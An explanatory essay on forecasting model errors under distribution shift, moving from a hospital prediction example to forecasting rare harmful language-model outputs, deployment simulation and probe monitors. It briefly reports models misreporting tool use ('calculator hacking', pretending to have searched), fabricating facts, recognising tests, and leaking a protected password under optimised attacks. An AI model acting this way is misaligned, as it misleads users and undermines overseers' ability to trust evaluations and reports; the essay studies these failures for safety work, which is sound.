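The task is to predict $Y$, say the severity of an illness, which is the sum of a hidden bodily state $C_1$, an observed cause $C_2$ and random noise. A laboratory measurement $X$ equals $C_1 - C_2$ plus its own noise, so it carries information about the hidden state. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Because the prediction is a number, the performance measure is mean squared error instead of accuracy.

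Suppose the variance of $X$ rises by $w$ at a new hospital. Either the patients vary more (extra noise in $C_1$) or the laboratory has become less reliable (extra noise in $X$). The joint distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ is the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of unlabelled data.

Zuo and Wang compare a predictor that uses only $C_2$ with one that also uses $X$. Take a case where the average of $C_1$ varied between the training hospitals, so that the second predictor gives $X$ a weight of 0.8. Their formulas then give these errors for $w = 9$:

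| New hospital | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| More varied patients | 11.00 | 2.04 |
| Less reliable laboratory | 2.00 | 7.44 |

The developer should keep $X$ in one case and drop it in the other. For the predictor that uses $X$, a forecast based on unlabelled data would have to be the same in both cases, although the predictor's error is more than three times as large in one as in the other. Measuring some patients twice would help tell the cases apart, because an unreliable laboratory would give different results for the same patient.

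### Holding out the far end

A tester can check an extrapolation method by hiding the largest tested shift, forecasting it from the smaller ones and comparing the forecast with the measurement. Take the predictor that uses $X$, and let the tester add noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to $X$. By Zuo and Wang's formula, the error is $1.68 + 0.64\,\delta^2$. The tester measures it at $\delta = 0$, 1, 2 and 3, with 1,000 examples each, and wants a forecast for $\delta = 4$. This table compares a line and a quadratic, each fitted to the first three points. For clarity, it uses the true errors without sampling noise:

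| $\delta$ | True error | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.75 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| 3 (held out) | 7.44 | 5.31 | 7.44 |
| 4 (forecast) | 11.92 | 6.59 | 11.92 |

The line misses the held-out value by 2.13. With 1,000 examples per point, the standard error of that difference is about 0.42, so the tester can confidently reject the line. Refitting the quadratic to all four points gives a forecast of 11.9 for $\delta = 4$, with a standard error of 0.8. With only 100 examples per point, the miss would be 1.6 standard errors, and the tester could easily have kept the line.

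Passing the check supports a curve only for the same kind of shift and a similar distance. If the new hospital's extra variance comes from its patients instead of its laboratory, the error at $\delta = 4$ is 2.32, not 11.92. The check would also miss a threshold just past the last measurement. If two curves both pass but give different forecasts for the deployment, the tester should report both, because the gap between them shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

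Holding out arbitrary training points can fail to show how badly a model extrapolates. Zuo and Wang predicted incomes in US states and Puerto Rico with a regression whose coefficients depended on summary statistics of each state's population. They tuned it by repeatedly holding out some of the training states, but its average error on new states was still 1.18, compared with 0.62 for ordinary regression. The difference came mainly from Alaska, whose statistics lay far outside the range of the training states. The error there was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression. Holding out the most unusual training states would have been a more relevant test.

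### Reporting a range

Instead of a single forecast, a tester can report bounds under a stated assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the slope outside the observed range is never more extreme than the slopes inside it. They developed the method for predicting an outcome from its inputs, but it can also be applied to a sweep. If the tested range ends at $d$, then for a larger shift

$$A(d) + b_{\min}(\delta - d) \;\le\; A(\delta) \;\le\; A(d) + b_{\max}(\delta - d),$$

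where $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest slopes in the tested range. The interval widens with distance, as it should.

The assumption fails when a curve keeps getting steeper. In the image sweeps by Dünkel and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy was 91%, 90%, 89% and 85% at the first four scales, so it fell by 1 to 4 points per step. Two steps later, the bounds would be 77% and 83%, but the measured accuracy was 72%. Pfister and Bühlmann also give a version that limits the curvature instead of the slope. It would be exact for the quadratic in the hospital example, where the slope-based upper bound is 11.28 but the true error is 11.92.

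Extending the tests is safer than refining the bounds. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual five severity levels can be too mild to make modern object detectors fail, and suggests applying a second, milder corruption on top of level 5. This adds little for Gaussian blur, since blurs with standard deviations of 6 and 2 pixels are equivalent to a single blur of only 6.3 pixels.

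Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, generated their own noisy images at nine severities. The first five match the standard benchmark, and the other four extend towards pure noise. A tester could fit a curve to the first five and check it on the other four. No classifier can do better than guessing on pure noise, so the tester also knows where the curve must end, but not where accuracy falls between the fifth severity and pure noise.

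## Can failures of language models and their monitors be forecast in the same way?

Some of these failures can be forecast, but the methods differ from a sweep along a shift parameter. The closest method extrapolates a straight line to larger numbers of queries from the same distribution. Another has a new model answer users' past messages, without extrapolating. None of these methods has a parameter that measures how far users' behaviour has changed.

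### More queries from one distribution

A language model's replies vary randomly, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, $p$. A test of 1,000 queries may contain none with a high $p$ even though a deployment of 100,000 would contain several. The team found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries.

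They first convert $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of queries that score above $\psi$. According to extreme-value theory, the maximum of many independent draws can settle, after rescaling, into only three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value $x$ is

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\big) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}.$$

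The logarithm of this is a straight line in $x$. Jones and colleagues therefore assume that $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$ for high scores, and fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in $n$ exceeds the score at which $S = 1/n$, which is

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the exponent by 2/3, so the forecast is 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

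The reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy with training. A language model's loss falls as a power of the computation spent on training, and picking the worst of $n$ queries is also a kind of optimisation. Even if the analogy holds, the line may bend, because a Gumbel distribution of maxima doesn't guarantee a straight line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that normally distributed scores also have Gumbel maxima, but the logarithm of $S$ for those scores is not linear.

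### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give one specific harmful answer. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, for this forecast and two related ones:

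| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row covers deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

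An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The errors varied widely. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such misses hardly matter in practice. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The average error fell from 2.0 orders with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

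In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Here $\log n$ takes the place of the shift parameter, but Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens if the distributions differ. Their longest extrapolation was just under three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude.

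*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extrapolates much less far, using estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst result among the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. This formula also requires the new queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries.

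### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the line's error to noise, curvature and missing kinds of query.

Fitting only ten points makes the forecast noisy, and the noise makes it too high on average. If the deployment is 100 times as large as the test and the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast equals the value expected for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This may be why Jones and colleagues' line overestimated more often than it underestimated.

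Curvature can push the forecast either way. If high scores are more common than a straight tail implies, the forecast is too low.

The most dangerous error comes from a kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If its share is $\varepsilon$, the chance of this happening with $m$ test queries and $n$ deployment queries is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\big[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

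If one query in 100 million triggers a certain kind of failure, a test of a million queries has a 99% chance of including none of these queries, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the test misses them, the extrapolated line describes only the other queries.

The problem also occurs with real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured how likely each of eleven models was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The line underestimated the highest score for all eleven.

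### Training a model to fail predictably

No method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare queries from its behaviour on common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its behaviour is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test part and a large part that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the test part and use its squared error on the highest deployment scores as the training loss.

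A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous on ordinary prompts, which would raise the line. This happened in one trial, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score.

In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password in its instructions secret from users. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained some. Training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

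The advantage was smaller elsewhere. For an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid, the reduction was 14-fold, about the same as training the agent to do its task better achieved. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score measured only the first word-piece of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

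### When deployment queries come from a different distribution

Schwarzer and Niekum also analyse what happens when the test and deployment distributions differ. The forecast's error gains an extra term,

$$\Delta(\log n) = q_{\text{test}}(\log n) - q_{\text{deploy}}(\log n),$$

where each $q$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds under that distribution. A negative value means that deployment is riskier than the line suggests.

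This term can be large even when the distributions differ little overall. In their proof, Schwarzer and Niekum replace two queries in every $n$ with a much riskier kind. When $n$ is a million, this can raise the one-in-a-million score by 3 while the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays near 0.00001. A rise of 3 would increase an elicitation probability of 0.01% to 63%. A general comparison of old and new traffic would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

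A limit on the tail itself is more useful. If every high score is at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the tester can allow for the shift by forecasting for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$, although it is hard to justify a value of $\rho$. In the earlier example with 100,000 queries, $\rho = 10$ raises the forecast from 1.7% to 6.5%.

In the password experiment, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 59, nearly the same reduction as without the shift. But the model had trained on samples of the deployment attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test a shift that the developer had failed to anticipate.

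### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with millions of users can use their conversations as the test set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random points in ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to the user's latest message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

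The team compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used the previous model's rates as the forecast. The other used "Challenging Prompts", a set of messages that had caused misbehaviour before. For each category these prompts covered, the team fitted a line relating earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their failure rates in real use, with both on a logarithmic scale. Like accuracy on the line, this method fits a line across models, but it had only three points.

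These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The team finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
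| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates in the categories that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7.

The evidence on exact rates is weaker. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even assuming no change gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. In the planned statistical test, simulation did not beat the no-change baseline ($p = 0.66$). Simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the no-change forecast is necessarily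 wrong for those categories, and a developer can't select categories this way before release.

### Were the users or the simulation to blame?

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of new conversations from the effect of an unrealistic simulation. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate when model $A$ continues conversations that users had with model $B$. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{actual}}.$$

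The first factor measures the effect of using conversations from the previous release, and the second measures how the simulation differs from the real product. The largest errors came mainly from the second factor. "Calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times more common than forecast. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

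That figure describes the change in conversations between two similar models. Forecasts were less accurate when the gap was longer. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones raised the average error across three releases from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. One study of coding agents used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, among other aids.

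### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be too optimistic even if the test covers the right topics. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, it did so at least 99% of the time, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

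The model's written reasoning showed a similar difference, with references to being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of tests for scheming. These figures make it less likely that test recognition distorted the simulated rates, but they don't measure how much recognition changes a model's behaviour.

### Failures too rare to simulate

Simulation also has a limited sample size. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

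In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate such small probabilities in stages. They draw random prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate variations of them whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three stages, the estimated probability is one in a thousand. They use this method to study very long and repetitive responses.

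The team drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another language model's representation of words. The estimates varied substantially when the team changed that distribution, and the team cautions against reading them as rates in deployment.

### Monitors under graded shifts

Developers can also monitor a language model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests probes that estimate whether an answer is correct. Its framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and takes the training data from increasingly different sources, which is the reverse of a sweep.

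The score is 1 if the probe ranks answers perfectly by reliability and 0 if it does no better than chance. The scores are averages over three datasets of short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, for probes that read the model's middle or last layer. The last column uses the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training.

| Probe's training data | Middle layer | Last layer | Answer's probability |
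|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mix of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The five rows are only a rough ranking. They differ in topic, answer length and difficulty as well as task, so a step from one row to the next has no fixed meaning. If the steps were treated as equal, a line through the first two middle-layer scores would predict −0.05 in the last row, where the true score is 0.32.

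The table comes from a single seed, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.35 may be noise. On one dataset of science questions, the middle-layer score had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.03 after training on matching data, 0.07 after training on the mix of other datasets and 0.10 after training on a different task. Averaging over three datasets reduced these standard deviations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. For the last layer, the score on the science questions after training on a different task was −0.33 with one seed, but the average over five seeds was −0.02.

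A simple probe trained on the new data can do well after a shift, so the activations still contain the relevant information, but their relation to correctness changes. One remedy is to rely more on the answer's probability when an input is far from the probe's training data. This kept the score between 0.57 and 0.61 in all shifted settings. It did not help with long answers, where the answer's probability was no better than chance.

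### Which changes in user behaviour break the forecasts?

Each method depends on something staying the same:

| Method | What varies | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the highest scores | Number of queries | The distribution of queries, especially the riskiest |
| Forecastable fine-tuning | Number of queries | The kinds of query sampled in training |
| Deployment simulation | The language model | The mix of conversations and the tools |
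| Probe | Source of the training data | The relation between activations and correctness |

More users sending the same kinds of query would not invalidate any of them. A change in the mix of familiar queries affects simulated rates most. Suppose web browsing accounts for 10% of replies and has 100 incidents per 100,000 replies, while everything else has 5. The overall rate is 14.5. If browsing grows to 20% of replies, the rate rises to 24, and a forecast based on the old mix is too low. The developer can correct this by reweighting, as with any mixture shift. Doubling the share of risky queries has less effect on the line through the highest scores, because it is equivalent to doubling $n$. In the earlier example, the forecast would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%.

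If two messages in a million use a new method of attack, it adds at most 0.2 incidents per 100,000 replies, which hardly changes the simulated rates. But it could raise the highest elicitation probability from almost zero to almost one. Fine-tuning would help only if the developer already had examples of the attack.

Probes can fail after milder changes. If users move from short questions to requests for summaries, a probe trained on the short questions may no longer detect bad answers, even if the language model's error rate stays the same.

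Users also adapt to the model. If a new model handles longer tasks, people will give it longer tasks, which conversations with the old model won't contain. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a sudden change in what models can do. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to a model, and suggest repeating the forecast on real queries during deployment. The line could then follow gradual changes in use, but would still miss an attack that nobody had tried.
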